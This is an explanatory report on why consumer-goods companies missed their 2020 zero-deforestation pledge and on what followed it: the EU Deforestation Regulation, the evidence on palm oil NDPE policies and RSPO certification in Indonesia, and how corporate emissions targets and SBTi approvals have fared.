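Some large companies admitted before the deadline that the target would be missed. In the summer of 2019 Cargill's chief executive, David MacLennan, wrote that the industry was "poised to fall short", as Just Food reported. That October Nestlé said it expected to have verified over 90% of its key commodities as deforestation-free by the end of 2020, up from 77% at the start of 2019. By March 2020 it had reached 85% and was aiming to finish by the end of 2022, according to FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation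 pledge after missing 2020 objectives*. Other companies had not reported their progress, so nobody can say how many members came close.

### Why members missed it

The Forum blamed its reliance on certification for the missed target. Ignacio Gavilan, its environmental sustainability director, said in 2019 that a "singular focus on certifications incentivised us all to think small". A year later his colleague Didier Bergeret told FoodNavigator that cleaning up individual supply chains through certification "was not agile enough" to address the many causes of deforestation, which he said included mining, wildfires and the growth of cities.

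Outside research supports part of this. Jopke and Schoneveld, writing for the Center for International Forestry Research (CIFOR), found that companies widely relied on certificates based on mass balance, which lets a processor mix certified and uncertified crops. For example, a mill that takes in 100 tonnes of certified palm oil and 900 tonnes of uncertified can sell 100 tonnes of the mixture as certified. A brand could therefore buy only certified oil from a mill that still took oil from newly cleared land.

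But companies also did not know where their own ingredients came from, which mining and city growth can't explain. In September 2019 the campaign group Rainforest Action Network linked several well-known brands to palm oil grown in a protected peat forest in Indonesia. Hershey told Just Food that it did not buy from the two mills in question but had no way of knowing whether their oil had reached it through its direct suppliers. Most of the companies in the CIFOR study relied on suppliers to say truthfully where goods came from, and their commitments to disclose suppliers and accept independent verification were weak.

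Members also had less buying power than the size of the Forum suggested, particularly over beef. Jopke and Schoneveld cite research finding that domestic markets accounted for more than 80% of beef-driven deforestation in seven tropical countries. A European supermarket that refuses Brazilian beef has little influence over a rancher who sells to Brazilian shoppers. Foreign buyers had more influence over soy and palm oil, because exports accounted for most of the clearing for those crops.

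Some of the clearing was also hard for any large buyer to influence. General Mills said that smallholders grew well over half of the palm oil in the Indonesian province of Aceh, and that the main risk there came from small independent growers outside the formal land concession system. Dropping these growers would hurt poor families and might only send their crops to less careful buyers. The CIFOR study concluded that companies needed to rely more on the authority of governments in producing countries, and Gavilan called on governments to step up enforcement against illegal clearing. The Forum's members also bought from many countries, often without public land records like those the soy traders had used.

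The World Resources Institute's *Ending Tropical Deforestation* calls the impact of the whole movement for deforestation-free supply chains "elusive".

The Forum's explanation that certification was too narrow a method also leaves out how little some members did. CDP found that most of the companies it studied had not certified everything they bought. Henriette Walz of the Rainforest Alliance told FoodNavigator that "efforts have simply not been enough", especially in carrying out the commitments, and that there had been much discussion over definitions. The Rainforest Alliance runs a certification scheme, so it has some interest in blaming the companies rather than the method, but CDP's figures support her assessment. A common definition and cut-off date in 2010 would have settled some of the discussion over definitions at the start.

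### What the failure cost

The main consequence for members seems to have been bad publicity. In a September 2019 letter published by Global Witness (2019), NGOs wrote that the companies were clearly going to fail, and they sent the letter again in June 2020. When the Forum launched its replacement programme, a Rainforest Action Network campaigner described the previous decade as one of "inaction, half-measures and greenwashing" (Taylor, 2020).

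The resolution gave the Forum no grounds to fine or expel members. Its wording probably also gave them some protection in court, since a promise to "help achieve" something is hard to break. Publicity was also uneven, because Nestlé and Cargill drew headlines by admitting that the target was out of reach, while a company that published no figures gave reporters much less to write about.

### The Forest Positive Coalition

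In September 2020, 17 members, including Nestlé, Unilever, Walmart and Carrefour, formed the Forest Positive Coalition of Action. Each agreed to follow a "roadmap" for every commodity, with indicators to report against. Bergeret told Taylor that the Forum would not set new deadlines for now. The first roadmaps covered palm oil, soy, and paper and packaging, but not beef. Members began reporting on beef in 2022.

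The new programme therefore had far fewer participants than the old pledge and, at first, covered fewer goods, but it was more demanding in other ways. Its aim covers the conversion of other natural ecosystems as well as forests and makes no allowance for replanting. Members are also supposed to press each supplier to stop deforestation across its whole business, which most companies in the CIFOR study had not demanded.

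The coalition's published results are mostly about reporting. The Consumer Goods Forum's *Forest Positive Coalition publishes 2025 report on deforestation and conversion free supply* (2026) states that 75% of members disclosed progress against the coalition's main indicators. The figure was 83% in the Forum's *Forest Positive Coalition 2024 report* (2024), yet the Forum described the later result as "sustained transparency". The Forum changed some of the soy indicators between the two reports, so the figures may not be fully comparable.

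The Forum also reports how many members have fully adopted its recommended method for calculating what share of their purchases is free of deforestation and conversion.

| Commodity | Members that consider it important to their business | Share that have adopted the method |
|---|---|---|
| Palm oil | 18 | 56% |
| Paper, pulp and packaging | 19 | 42% |
| Beef | 11 | 36% |

If the percentages refer to the members in the middle column, they equal ten companies for palm oil, eight for paper and four for beef. The Forum called adoption for soy "mixed" and gave no percentage.

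Members supply all of this information themselves and decide which commodities matter to their business. The Consumer Goods Forum checks that the reports are public, according to its *Forest Positive Coalition Reporting Methodology 2025* (2025), but it cannot calculate an overall result because members' methods differ too much. Nineteen of the 22 current members reported in 2025. The charts of deforestation-free shares leave out some of the supplies that are hardest to trace, including most palm oil derivatives and the soy fed to animals that produce manufacturers' meat and dairy ingredients.

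Individual companies do publish results. *PepsiCo improves deforestation-free sourcing for key commodities* (Gonsalves, 2026) reports that the company raised the deforestation-free share of its palm oil, sugar cane and similar ingredients from 90% in 2024 to 94% in 2025. Five years after the 2020 deadline, it had still not reached 100%.

### The EU Deforestation Regulation

The EU has since made part of the pledge compulsory. Its Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, soya, oil palm and wood, and adds cocoa, coffee and rubber. Companies may sell these goods and many products made from them in the EU, or export them from it, only if they come from land not deforested since 31 December 2020, the cut-off date given in the European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation*. Planting trees elsewhere does not offset clearing. Producers must also have followed their own country's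 laws.

The company that first puts the goods on the EU market generally has to find out where they were grown, assess the risk of deforestation and file a statement in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), which amended the law, requires national authorities to check at least 1% of the companies dealing in goods from low-risk countries each year, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. Authorities can confiscate goods and the revenue from them. Each member state's maximum fine for companies must be at least 4% of their yearly EU turnover. The law has the cut-off date, monitoring and penalties that the 2010 resolution lacked.

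The EU's deforestation regulation doesn't cover everything the Forum's members promised. Soy from land cleared in 2022 can still go to China, already the largest buyer of Amazon soy. The 2025 amendment also moved most of the work away from consumer brands. A food maker that buys palm oil from an importer no longer has to file its own due diligence statement. It must keep the importer's reference number and, if it is large, register in the database and look into any well-founded concern about the goods. Brands that import ingredients themselves still have the full duties.

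The EU has twice postponed the start of its Deforestation Regulation. UNEP's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023) gives the original dates, Linklaters' *EU Deforestation Regulation final green light for the one-year postponement* the dates after the first delay, and the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation* the current ones.

| Version of the law | Start for large companies | Start for most micro and small companies |
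|---|---|---|
| Original, May 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
| First postponement, December 2024 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Second postponement, December 2025 | 30 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

Legislators attributed the second delay to much heavier expected traffic on the database and to companies' and governments' need for more time to prepare. In July 2026 the Commission also removed leather from the list of products and added soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives, according to CDX's *EU Commission Adopts New Measures Ahead of EUDR Application in December 2026* (2026).

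*The EUDR is on the horizon* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reports that most of the industry supports the law, including the chocolate makers Barry Callebaut and Ferrero, while the United States strongly opposes it. The Commission has confirmed that enforcement will begin on 30 December 2026, according to Green Queen's *EU Confirms 2026 Deadline for Deforestation Regulation Amid US Pressure*. Both earlier postponements became law only days before the rules were due to apply.

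## Palm oil: company no-deforestation policies and RSPO certification

Companies have two main ways to avoid buying palm oil linked to deforestation. They can choose RSPO-certified oil, or they can refuse to deal with any supplier that clears forest, certified or not. Both approaches spread while forest clearing for palm oil in Indonesia, the largest producer, fell by more than 80% from its peak around 2010. Researchers have found that certification saved a small amount of forest, but have found no measurable effect from refusing to deal with suppliers that clear forest.

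### How RSPO certification works

Auditors examine a palm oil mill together with its supply base, which includes the company's own plantations and those of smallholders under contract to it. The company hires and pays the auditors. About a fifth of the world's palm oil comes from mills that have passed these audits.

Since November 2005 the RSPO's standard has barred growers from clearing primary forest or land of "high conservation value", such as the habitat of rare species. For years it left large gaps. Growers could still clear logged or degraded forest outside the protected areas and plant on smaller patches of peat (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018, *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*). Companies and NGOs had agreed to these terms as a compromise in 2013. A revision in late 2018 added protection for forests that store a lot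 of carbon.

A company can be a member of the RSPO without having certified anything. Members submit a plan with dates for certifying all their plantations, but the RSPO sets no common deadline. In Carlson and colleagues' database, only 34 of the 59 member companies had any certified plantations.

Outsiders can also file a complaint against a member with the RSPO's Complaints Panel, which can order the member to fix the problem. The process can be slow. In September 2024 the panel issued directives in a case against the Indonesian grower PT Inecda. The RSPO's *Minutes of the Complaints Panel meeting* (2025) show that by June 2025 the panel had endorsed a plan and schedule for carrying them out and was waiting for that month's progress report.

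### What the traders' policies added

In December 2013 Wilmar, one of the largest palm oil traders, promised "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" throughout its supply chain. Other companies made similar promises, now known as NDPE policies, around the same time, as consumer brands worked towards their 2020 target. These policies covered 74% of palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia by November 2017 and 83% by 2020, according to Eco-Business' *Why deforestation has hit a historic low in Indonesia*.

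A trader's "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policy applies to all its suppliers. In *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) found that few companies stand between growers and the market. They counted 2,644 oil palm concessions (areas licensed for plantations) and 1,222 mills, but only 75 refineries, which belonged to 32 groups. Of the concessions they could link to a main refining company, 86% sold to one with a no-deforestation policy.

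Traders enforce the policies by logging complaints against suppliers on public grievance lists and suspending suppliers that break the rules. They depend heavily on outsiders to find the breaches.

### How a supplier gets suspended

Enforcement often begins with satellite images. Mighty Earth, an American campaign group, searches high-resolution images for new clearings and reports them to more than two dozen large palm oil companies. It then presses traders to suspend the growers responsible, which they sometimes do within 48 hours, according to Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026).

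Satellite monitoring detected more than 3,600 hectares of forest loss between 2023 and 2025 in areas linked to the First Borneo Group. The group had no mills in some of the regions where it was expanding, so it sold its fruit to other companies' mills, whose oil could then reach the big traders. Investigators traced one delivery to a mill more than 350 kilometres away by road. Buyers often assume that a mill's fruit comes from within about 50 kilometres, and a trader that monitored only that area would have missed these plantations.

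After campaigners presented their evidence, some mills said they would stop buying from First Borneo. The group cleared 2,940 hectares of forest in 2025, the second-largest total of any group in Indonesia, according to Nusantara Atlas' *Palm-Oil-Driven Deforestation Stable in Indonesia in 2025 but Doubles in Papua*. It is unclear how much of this clearing happened after the mills dropped the group.

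To win back customers that have suspended it, a grower generally has to stop clearing forest and make up for what it destroyed, for example by restoring land elsewhere. Earthqualizer, an organisation that monitors plantations for traders and brands, reports that many companies have not yet met these recovery obligations despite years of documented violations.

### Where a suspended grower can sell

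A suspended grower loses little if another mill will buy its fruit. Switching is common in this market. Stigler and colleagues found that a refining company that bought from a mill one year had only a 47% chance of buying from it again the next.

Even if NDPE policies kept fruit from newly cleared land out of 83% of refining capacity, the other 17% could also easily absorb it, provided the fruit could reach a mill that would accept it in time. Indonesia has roughly 16 million hectares of oil palm plantations, based on figures in Trase's *Indonesian palm oil exports and deforestation*, and growers now clear about 31,000 hectares of forest a year for new ones, or 0.2% of that area.

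Many of those buyers are in Indonesia. Trase, which maps commodity supply chains, found that companies with no-deforestation pledges handled 98% of the Indonesian palm oil exported to the United States, the EU and the UK in 2022, but those markets took only 9% of Indonesia's production. Indonesia used 44% of its palm oil at home that year and more than half in 2024, according to Eco-Business' *Domestic demand eclipses exports in Indonesia's palm oil deforestation*. SEI's *Two-thirds of palm oil deforestation in Indonesia linked to domestic demand* (2026) reports that Trase data link two-thirds of the country's palm oil deforestation to this domestic demand.

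Some growers have not needed to look for other buyers. The plantation company PT Borneo Citra Persada Jaya has ranked among Indonesia's top palm oil deforesters almost every year since 2018. Yet Wilmar and another large trader, SD Guthrie, listed the mill inside PT Borneo's plantation area as a supplier, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Broken promises and palm oil*. The agency asked all the companies that listed the mill how it had entered their supply chains, and none could explain.

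### How much forest certification saved

Carlson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of certification from self-selection. They assembled a database of 2,331 Indonesian plantations covering 18.8 million hectares and used satellite data to measure forest loss and fires from 2001 to 2015. They matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones, then compared how clearing changed after a company announced that it would seek certification.

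Certified plantations lost 6.6% of their forest a year, a third less than the estimated 9.8% they would have lost without certification. The effect was clear in Indonesian Borneo but not statistically significant in Sumatra. In their main results, the researchers counted only areas with more than 90% tree cover as forest. They found no significant effect when they lowered the threshold to 60% or 30%.

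The researchers found no effect of certification on the clearing of peat forest. Fires appeared to become somewhat less common, but certified and uncertified plantations already followed different trends before certification, so the researchers did not attribute the change to certification.

The one-third reduction in deforestation saved little forest because the certified plantations had little left. By 2015 they held about 33,000 hectares of forest, less than 1% of what remained on Indonesian oil palm plantations. Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification had saved about 2,100 hectares by then. Indonesian plantations as a whole lost about 2.4 million hectares of forest between 2000 and 2015.

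Certified plantations lost 84% of the forest they held in 2000, and 97% of this clearing came before the companies announced that they would seek certification. Uncertified plantations lost 38%. Carlson and colleagues treated this as a difference in the kind of plantation that applied for certification. But they point out that companies planning to certify had a reason to clear forest before 2010, when the RSPO began to penalise new planting without a conservation assessment. If some companies did so, the estimated benefit of certification is too high.

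### Did certification move the clearing elsewhere?

A certified mill can also affect forest clearing on land it does not own. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict studied this in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification* (2020). They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over the land within reach of a palm oil mill and recorded when each forested point lost its trees between 2004 and 2016. They then tested whether clearing changed as more of the nearby mills, or more of the landowner's other plantations, became certified.

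The result depended on how the government had zoned the land. In the official forest estate, where growing oil palm is largely illegal, certification elsewhere saved about 4,900 hectares of forest. On land zoned for farming and other uses, it led to the loss of about 4,600 hectares. Certified mills may have begun asking suppliers to prove that their fruit was grown legally, which would have encouraged farmers to clear forest where the law allowed it.

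These effects nearly cancelled out, so leakage did not erase the roughly 2,800 hectares of forest that certification saved on certified land. But even the highest estimate of the forest saved, counting direct and indirect effects, was less than 2% of the 1.4 million hectares lost on Kalimantan's oil palm concessions after certification began in 2009.

Both studies end before the RSPO revised its standard in 2018 to protect more types of forest and require certified mills to check that fruit from outside suppliers was legal. Certification may therefore work better now than these estimates suggest, although by 2018 growers were clearing much less forest anyway.

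### How far clearing has fallen

The Indonesian group Auriga found that clearing for oil palm peaked in 2012 at nearly 315,000 hectares, according to Eco-Business' *Indonesia is cutting down less forest for palm oil*. Trase, which counts only industrial plantations, found that clearing averaged 32,406 hectares a year from 2018 to 2022, or 18% of the level from 2008 to 2012.

Deforestation for palm oil in Indonesia has stopped falling. Nusantara Atlas, a satellite monitoring service, measured 30,956 hectares in 2024 and 31,073 in 2025, although the area of new plantations shrank by 18%. Clearing doubled to 7,333 hectares in Indonesian Papua, while the conversion of peatland across the country fell by 35% to 7,593 hectares. Auriga counted more in 2025, with 37,910 hectares cleared inside oil palm concessions, according to Reuters' *Indonesian forest loss surges by 66% in 2025* (2026).

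### Whether the traders' policies caused the fall

Most companies adopted their NDPE policies in 2013 and 2014, just as clearing began to drop. Stigler and colleagues tested whether the policies contributed to the drop by comparing concessions linked to companies with and without no-deforestation policies. They made the comparison twice, first by who owned the mill that took the fruit and then by which refining company was the mill's main buyer. They identified the companies with policies mainly from SPOTT, a public database that rates palm oil companies.

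| Concessions | Number | Forest cleared per year, 2001–2012 | Forest cleared per year, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner has a policy | 328 | 7.10% | 0.48% |
| Mill owner has no policy | 164 | 7.12% | 0.62% |
| Main buyer has a policy | 204 | 8.42% | 0.42% |
| Main buyer has no policy | 27 | 9.56% | 1.06% |

Suppliers largely complied. Only about 3% of the concessions under a policy lost more than 1% of their forest a year between 2018 and 2020. But clearing fell almost as much where the mill's owner had no policy, and the difference of about 0.12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The comparison by buyer is less reliable, because it includes only 27 concessions without a policy and the two groups' trends in clearing already differed before the policies began.

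These results do not rule out an effect. The margin of error on the ownership comparison runs from about 1.4 percentage points less clearing to 1.2 points more. Concessions under a policy lost only 0.48% of their forest a year, so they could have lost nearly 2% without it and this study might not have detected the difference. The policies may also have reduced clearing in the comparison group, because a grower whose current buyer has no policy may still leave its forest standing in case its next buyer has one. Stigler and colleagues accept that this could make their estimate too low, but when they tried comparison groups less exposed to the policies, they found either no effect or results they could not trust.

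Global Canopy's *Deforestation for palm oil exports falls in Indonesia* (2022) reported that exporters with no-deforestation pledges had 30% less deforestation risk per tonne than those without. In Trase's newer data, this advantage had disappeared. Exporters with pledges were linked to 0.27 hectares of deforestation per 1,000 tonnes of palm oil, and those without to 0.23. Both figures were far below the industry average of 8.7 in 2012.

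### Prices, licences and the forest that was left

Palm oil prices are one likely reason for the fall. *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion* (Gaveau, Locatelli and colleagues, 2022) found that plantation growth and forest loss in the country closely followed the price of crude palm oil from 2001 to 2019. The price was much lower from 2018 to 2020 than before 2012, so growers had less reason to pay for new plantations.

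Many growers also had little forest left to clear. Among the concessions Stigler and colleagues studied, forest covered only 11% of the land by 2012 in those under a policy and 10% in those without one.

The government had meanwhile tightened its rules. In 2011 it stopped issuing new concessions in primary forest and on peatland, in 2016 it banned the clearing of deep peat, and from 2018 to 2021 it issued no new oil palm licences. Critics say these rules had loopholes and the government enforced them poorly. The licence moratorium also cannot directly explain much of the fall that Stigler and colleagues measured, because they looked only at existing concessions. It may have saved forest elsewhere by preventing new concessions.

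None of these explanations fully accounts for why clearing has stayed near 30,000 hectares a year since 2021, when prices began to rise and the licence moratorium ended. Indonesia's oil palm concessions also still contain 2.4 million hectares of intact forest, according to Trase. Growers may be slow to respond because they stopped clearing for years and new plantations are expensive to start. But this is also the period when the traders' policies could have mattered most, and Stigler and colleagues' data end in 2020.

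### Can paid auditors be trusted?

An auditor who fails a grower may lose a customer, and NGOs have long questioned whether the RSPO's auditors are independent enough. Outsiders have had trouble checking the auditors' work because certified growers did not have to publish the boundaries of the areas they had promised to protect. The fall in clearing that Carlson and colleagues measured suggests that the audits were more than a formality, but the lack of any effect on peat supports the critics.

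A recent dispute over peat shows that compliance can depend on definitions. Nusantara Atlas found that in 2025 the Belgian company SIPEF converted 109 hectares of peatland on an RSPO-certified concession in Sumatra. Independent assessors had at first marked the area as unsuitable for development. SIPEF replied that its ban on new peat planting applied only to new development areas, and that it had planted this land before. Older satellite images show little sign of established plantations there.

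In its latest impact report, the RSPO says its members have set aside more than 550,000 hectares for protection, according to Eco-Business' *Certified Sustainable Palm Oil market share signals potential for 40%*. That figure does not show how much of this land growers would otherwise have cleared.

The traders' own checks are often weaker than an RSPO audit. Mongabay reports that the research firm Sustainalytics looked at 17 important palm oil buyers and found that 65% did not regularly audit their suppliers.

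### Smallholders

Independent smallholders grow about 40% of Indonesia's palm oil. They often sell to brokers, who mix fruit from many farms before taking it to a mill. Mill operators usually know the broker's name but not where the fruit grew. A trader can either accept fruit that may come from cleared land or drop the brokers, which would also shut out farmers who have cleared no forest.

Researchers at Cambridge and ETH Zurich who studied this problem recommend that companies explain their policies better, help farmers trace their fruit and pay them more for complying, according to Trase. The RSPO has had a separate standard for independent smallholders since 2019 and says certification has generated $7.9 million for small farmers. Danone says it can trace 98% of its palm oil to the plantation, and Colgate-Palmolive reported 81% for 2024.

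### Shadow companies

A family or investor can own a certified company that sells to careful buyers and a separate one that clears forest, which campaigners call a shadow company. If traders suspend the shadow company, its owners can keep selling through the certified one.

In 2021 NGOs complained to the RSPO that First Resources, a palm oil producer based in Singapore, secretly controlled three firms linked to deforestation. The RSPO's panel dismissed the complaint in 2025, according to Mongabay's *RSPO sparks NGO outrage for dismissing complaint over alleged shadow companies* (2025). The case depended on how the RSPO's membership rules define a corporate group, as Forest Peoples Programme's *Why the RSPO's latest appeals decision* explains.

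An appeals panel upheld the decision that December, along with a three-month suspension of First Resources' membership for disclosure failures. The company remained a member during the suspension and did not have to take corrective action, according to MT Newswires' *RSPO Upholds Decision Clearing First Resources from Breach of Rules* (2025). First Resources says the RSPO's investigation confirmed that the company had not broken the membership rules or its NDPE commitments.

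The ruling did not solve the wider problem of deforestation by companies linked to the same owners. Nusantara Atlas identifies the Fangiono family as the owners of First Resources. It attributes 30% of Indonesia's palm oil deforestation in 2025, about 9,355 hectares, to other companies linked to the family. NGOs want the RSPO to treat companies with the same ultimate owners as one group.

Buyers can act without waiting for the RSPO to change its rules. Unilever keeps a list of companies it will not buy from, which can include growers that have never supplied it. Mongabay reports that Unilever and Hershey also apply their standards to other crops, because under most NDPE policies a company can clear forest for timber, coconut or sugar cane and still sell its palm oil as deforestation-free.

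### New pressure from biodiesel

Stigler and colleagues conclude that most palm oil from Indonesia's industrial concessions would probably comply with the EU's new deforestation law, because growers cleared the land long before the 2020 cut-off date. Edi Suhardi argues in *The twilight of RSPO* (2026) that the law shows the limits of voluntary certification and that government regulation is replacing it.

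The EU's law will not apply to palm oil that Indonesians use as fuel. Indonesia's government wants to raise the share of palm oil in diesel and is considering turning millions of hectares of "degraded forests" into plantations, according to *Biodiesel push risks reviving palm oil deforestation* (Hanung, 2026). Stigler and colleagues think no-deforestation policies could have a larger effect when growers have stronger reasons to clear forest. If the biodiesel plan goes ahead, researchers will be able to test this by comparing growers who sell to companies that have such policies with growers who sell elsewhere.

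## Corporate emissions targets and net-zero pledges

A company that promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions usually sets the target, measures its progress and reports the result itself. Most companies with targets for 2020 reported meeting them. Nearly a third stopped reporting, and those that admitted missing their targets suffered no measurable penalty as a group. European courts have since ruled against several companies over their climate advertising, though not for failing to cut emissions.

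### How a climate target is built

An emissions target is a promised cut between a base year and a target year. An early base year lets a company count cuts it has already made. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015 and 85,000 in 2025, and now promises a 30% cut by 2030. If the base year is 2015, the company has to reach 70,000 tonnes and has already made half the cut, whereas a 2025 base year would require it to reach 59,500 tonnes.

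Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, for instance from its furnaces and lorries. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers and customers. An oil company's Scope 3 includes the burning of the fuel it sells, so a target for Scopes 1 and 2 leaves out most of the emissions connected with its business.

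An absolute target limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output. The Dutch airline KLM aims by 2030 to emit 12% less carbon dioxide in total than in 2019 and 30% less per passenger-kilometre, according to a judgment of the District Court of Amsterdam (2024). If KLM exactly met both targets, it would fly about 26% more passenger-kilometres than in 2019 (0.88 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.26).

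Companies can also buy offsets, which means paying others to reduce or absorb emissions, for example by planting trees, and subtracting the result from their own. A company may call itself carbon neutral largely because it has bought offsets. A net-zero target is supposed to be stricter, requiring deep cuts first and allowing removals only for the emissions that remain.

### Who approves the targets

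The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity whose partners include CDP, the UN Global Compact and WWF, is the main body that approves corporate emissions targets. It assesses whether a company's planned cuts are steep enough to fit global climate goals. By the end of 2025 it had validated targets for 9,764 companies, according to SBTi (2026).

Under the rules most of these companies used, a near-term target runs for five to ten years. In most sectors, a company with a net-zero target must eliminate at least 90% to 95% of its emissions and neutralise the rest. *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026) explains that these rules don't allow companies to use offsets to meet their targets.

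SBTi's approval has so far applied to a company's target, not to what the company did afterwards. It is also a poor guide to how companies compare. SBTi approved the 2030 and 2050 targets of the fast-fashion company Shein, which put Shein in the same category as H&M. But Hans and Mooldijk of the NewClimate Institute, a research group that rates companies' climate plans, see substantial differences between the two companies' strategies.

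### What became of the targets for 2020

The best evidence on whether companies meet their emissions targets is Jiang and colleagues' study of 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. Jiang and colleagues used companies' answers to CDP's yearly questionnaire and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%. The companies' combined Scope 1 emissions were about 5% of the world total.

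The researchers classified each target using the company's last report on it, then searched for press releases and news articles about the outcome.

| Outcome | How the researchers defined it | Companies | Issued a press release | Received news coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The last report gave progress of 100% or the status "achieved" | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | The company was still reporting in 2021 but had not reached the target | 88 | 0 | 3 |
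| Disappeared | The last report came before 2021 and the company had not reached the target | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Many companies had several targets. The study counted a company as failed if it failed any of them, but as disappeared only if it had neither met nor failed another. A company that met one target and quietly dropped a second is therefore among the 633 counted as having met their targets. The study also leaves out companies that stopped answering the questionnaire. For both reasons, the number that let a target lapse is probably higher than 320.

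Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them. Companies whose targets disappeared had been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. The energy sector had only two open failures, but about 39% of its companies let their targets disappear, the highest share of any sector.

Targets also disappeared more often in countries that put a price on carbon or required companies to disclose environmental data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it openly. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may report success less reliably. Companies whose emissions drew more press attention met their targets more often and dropped them less often, though the attention may not have been the cause.

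### What a missed target cost

Jiang and colleagues looked for a reaction from investors, the media and rating agencies.

Neither share prices nor trading volumes moved significantly in response to a missed target. For share prices, the study compared each company's return over three days with the return that the wider market's movement would predict, around three kinds of event: CDP's release of the 2020 data to investors in October 2021, the publication of companies' sustainability reports, and news coverage of the target's outcome.

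For the slower reactions, the study compared changes at companies that missed their targets with changes at those that met them, before and after those outcomes became public. The measures were a data service's scores for the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings from two agencies, and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, which was available only for American companies. None showed a significant penalty, except in a further test where the rating agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

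Few people may have known about the failures. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, but only 26 companies acknowledged in them that they had missed their targets, and 16 of those used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Only three failures reached the news, and the companies responsible, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, had all admitted them in their reports.

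Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected, and FedEx's about 4.2% worse, between the day before an article about the company's missed emissions target and ten days after it. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused this, and other news could have moved the shares in that period. But if the articles did contribute, the companies were penalized for being honest about missing their targets, while those that had dropped their targets attracted no coverage.

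Companies had already gained better ratings and press by announcing their targets. The media covered the announcements of 89 companies but the results of only 51. Companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues think some of these later companies may have noticed that companies faced no consequences for missing targets, and made promises they did not intend to keep.

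Investors have responded less favorably than the rating agencies. In the study of 2020 targets, share prices did not react significantly to the announcements. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined a much larger set of 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell, and fell further when the company gave more credible details. The companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently expected those companies to spend money keeping their promises. The paper suggests that companies set such targets anyway because the benefits come later, when governments regulate emissions, and because some executives' pay depends on environmental goals.

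### Is it better to miss an ambitious target?

Most companies that missed their 2020 targets cannot fairly claim that they aimed high and still cut more than an easy target would have required. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, and that the companies that failed had cut their emissions less than those that succeeded.

The defence is somewhat stronger for the companies whose targets disappeared. As a group, their emissions cuts did not differ significantly from those of the companies that succeeded, and some had replaced their 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But most of those whose results the researchers could calculate would have missed the original target. A company with a good reason for changing its target could have explained that reason and still reported its final result against the old target.

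Companies may also overreach more often. The study covered only Scopes 1 and 2, where companies have the most control, and the typical target was modest compared with net zero. A company that promises to cut its Scope 3 emissions depends on suppliers and customers, and may fail despite serious effort.

Heavy penalties for missing a target could lead companies to promise less. Penalties for failing to report would not, because any company can publish its result. Disclosing a missed target is also useful to others. When FedEx explained that it could not get enough sustainable aviation fuel, the trade press began to pay attention to the shortage.

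### SBTi's removed commitments

A company that publicly commits to setting a target with SBTi has two years to get it approved. SBTi used to quietly remove companies that missed this deadline from its public list, but it now keeps them there with the label "commitment removed", according to edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges*.

In 2024 the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies. Stone's *'Commitment removed'* lists Microsoft, Unilever, Procter & Gamble and Diageo among more than 200 businesses that lost a short-term or net-zero commitment. In most cases, the label "commitment removed" means that SBTi did not approve a target in time. It does not mean that the company missed an emissions target or gave up its own goal.

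About a year later, only 17 of the 239 labelled companies had an approved target, according to Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*. Some were waiting for SBTi to finish revising its rules, and others, such as the retailer Carrefour, had turned to different standards. A company can therefore leave the scheme without much trouble.

Across the whole scheme, however, more companies are now following through. ESG Dive reports that the share with a commitment but no approved target fell from 30% in 2024 to 21% at the end of 2025.

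### SBTi's new rules

In June 2026 SBTi published a new version of its standard, which takes effect on 31 January 2027. Companies can keep submitting targets under the old rules for a year after that.

| | Old rules (version 1.3.1) | New rules (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Net-zero target | Required | Optional |
| Length of near-term target | 5–10 years | 5 years |
| Base year | A past year | The latest year with full data |
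| Plan for meeting the target | Not required | Required, with approval from the top of the company |
| Outside check of emissions data | Not required | Required for larger companies |
| Assessment at the end of the target period | None | Required, with an outside check for larger companies |

Companies could already set near-term targets without a net-zero target under a separate set of SBTi rules. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) replaces both those rules and the old net-zero standard, so making the net-zero target optional is a smaller change than it seems.

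The end-of-period assessment addresses the main problem with the 2020 targets, that companies could stop reporting. But companies will pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", and a company that misses its target can stay in the scheme if it reports its progress, explains what went wrong and cuts emissions faster in the next period.

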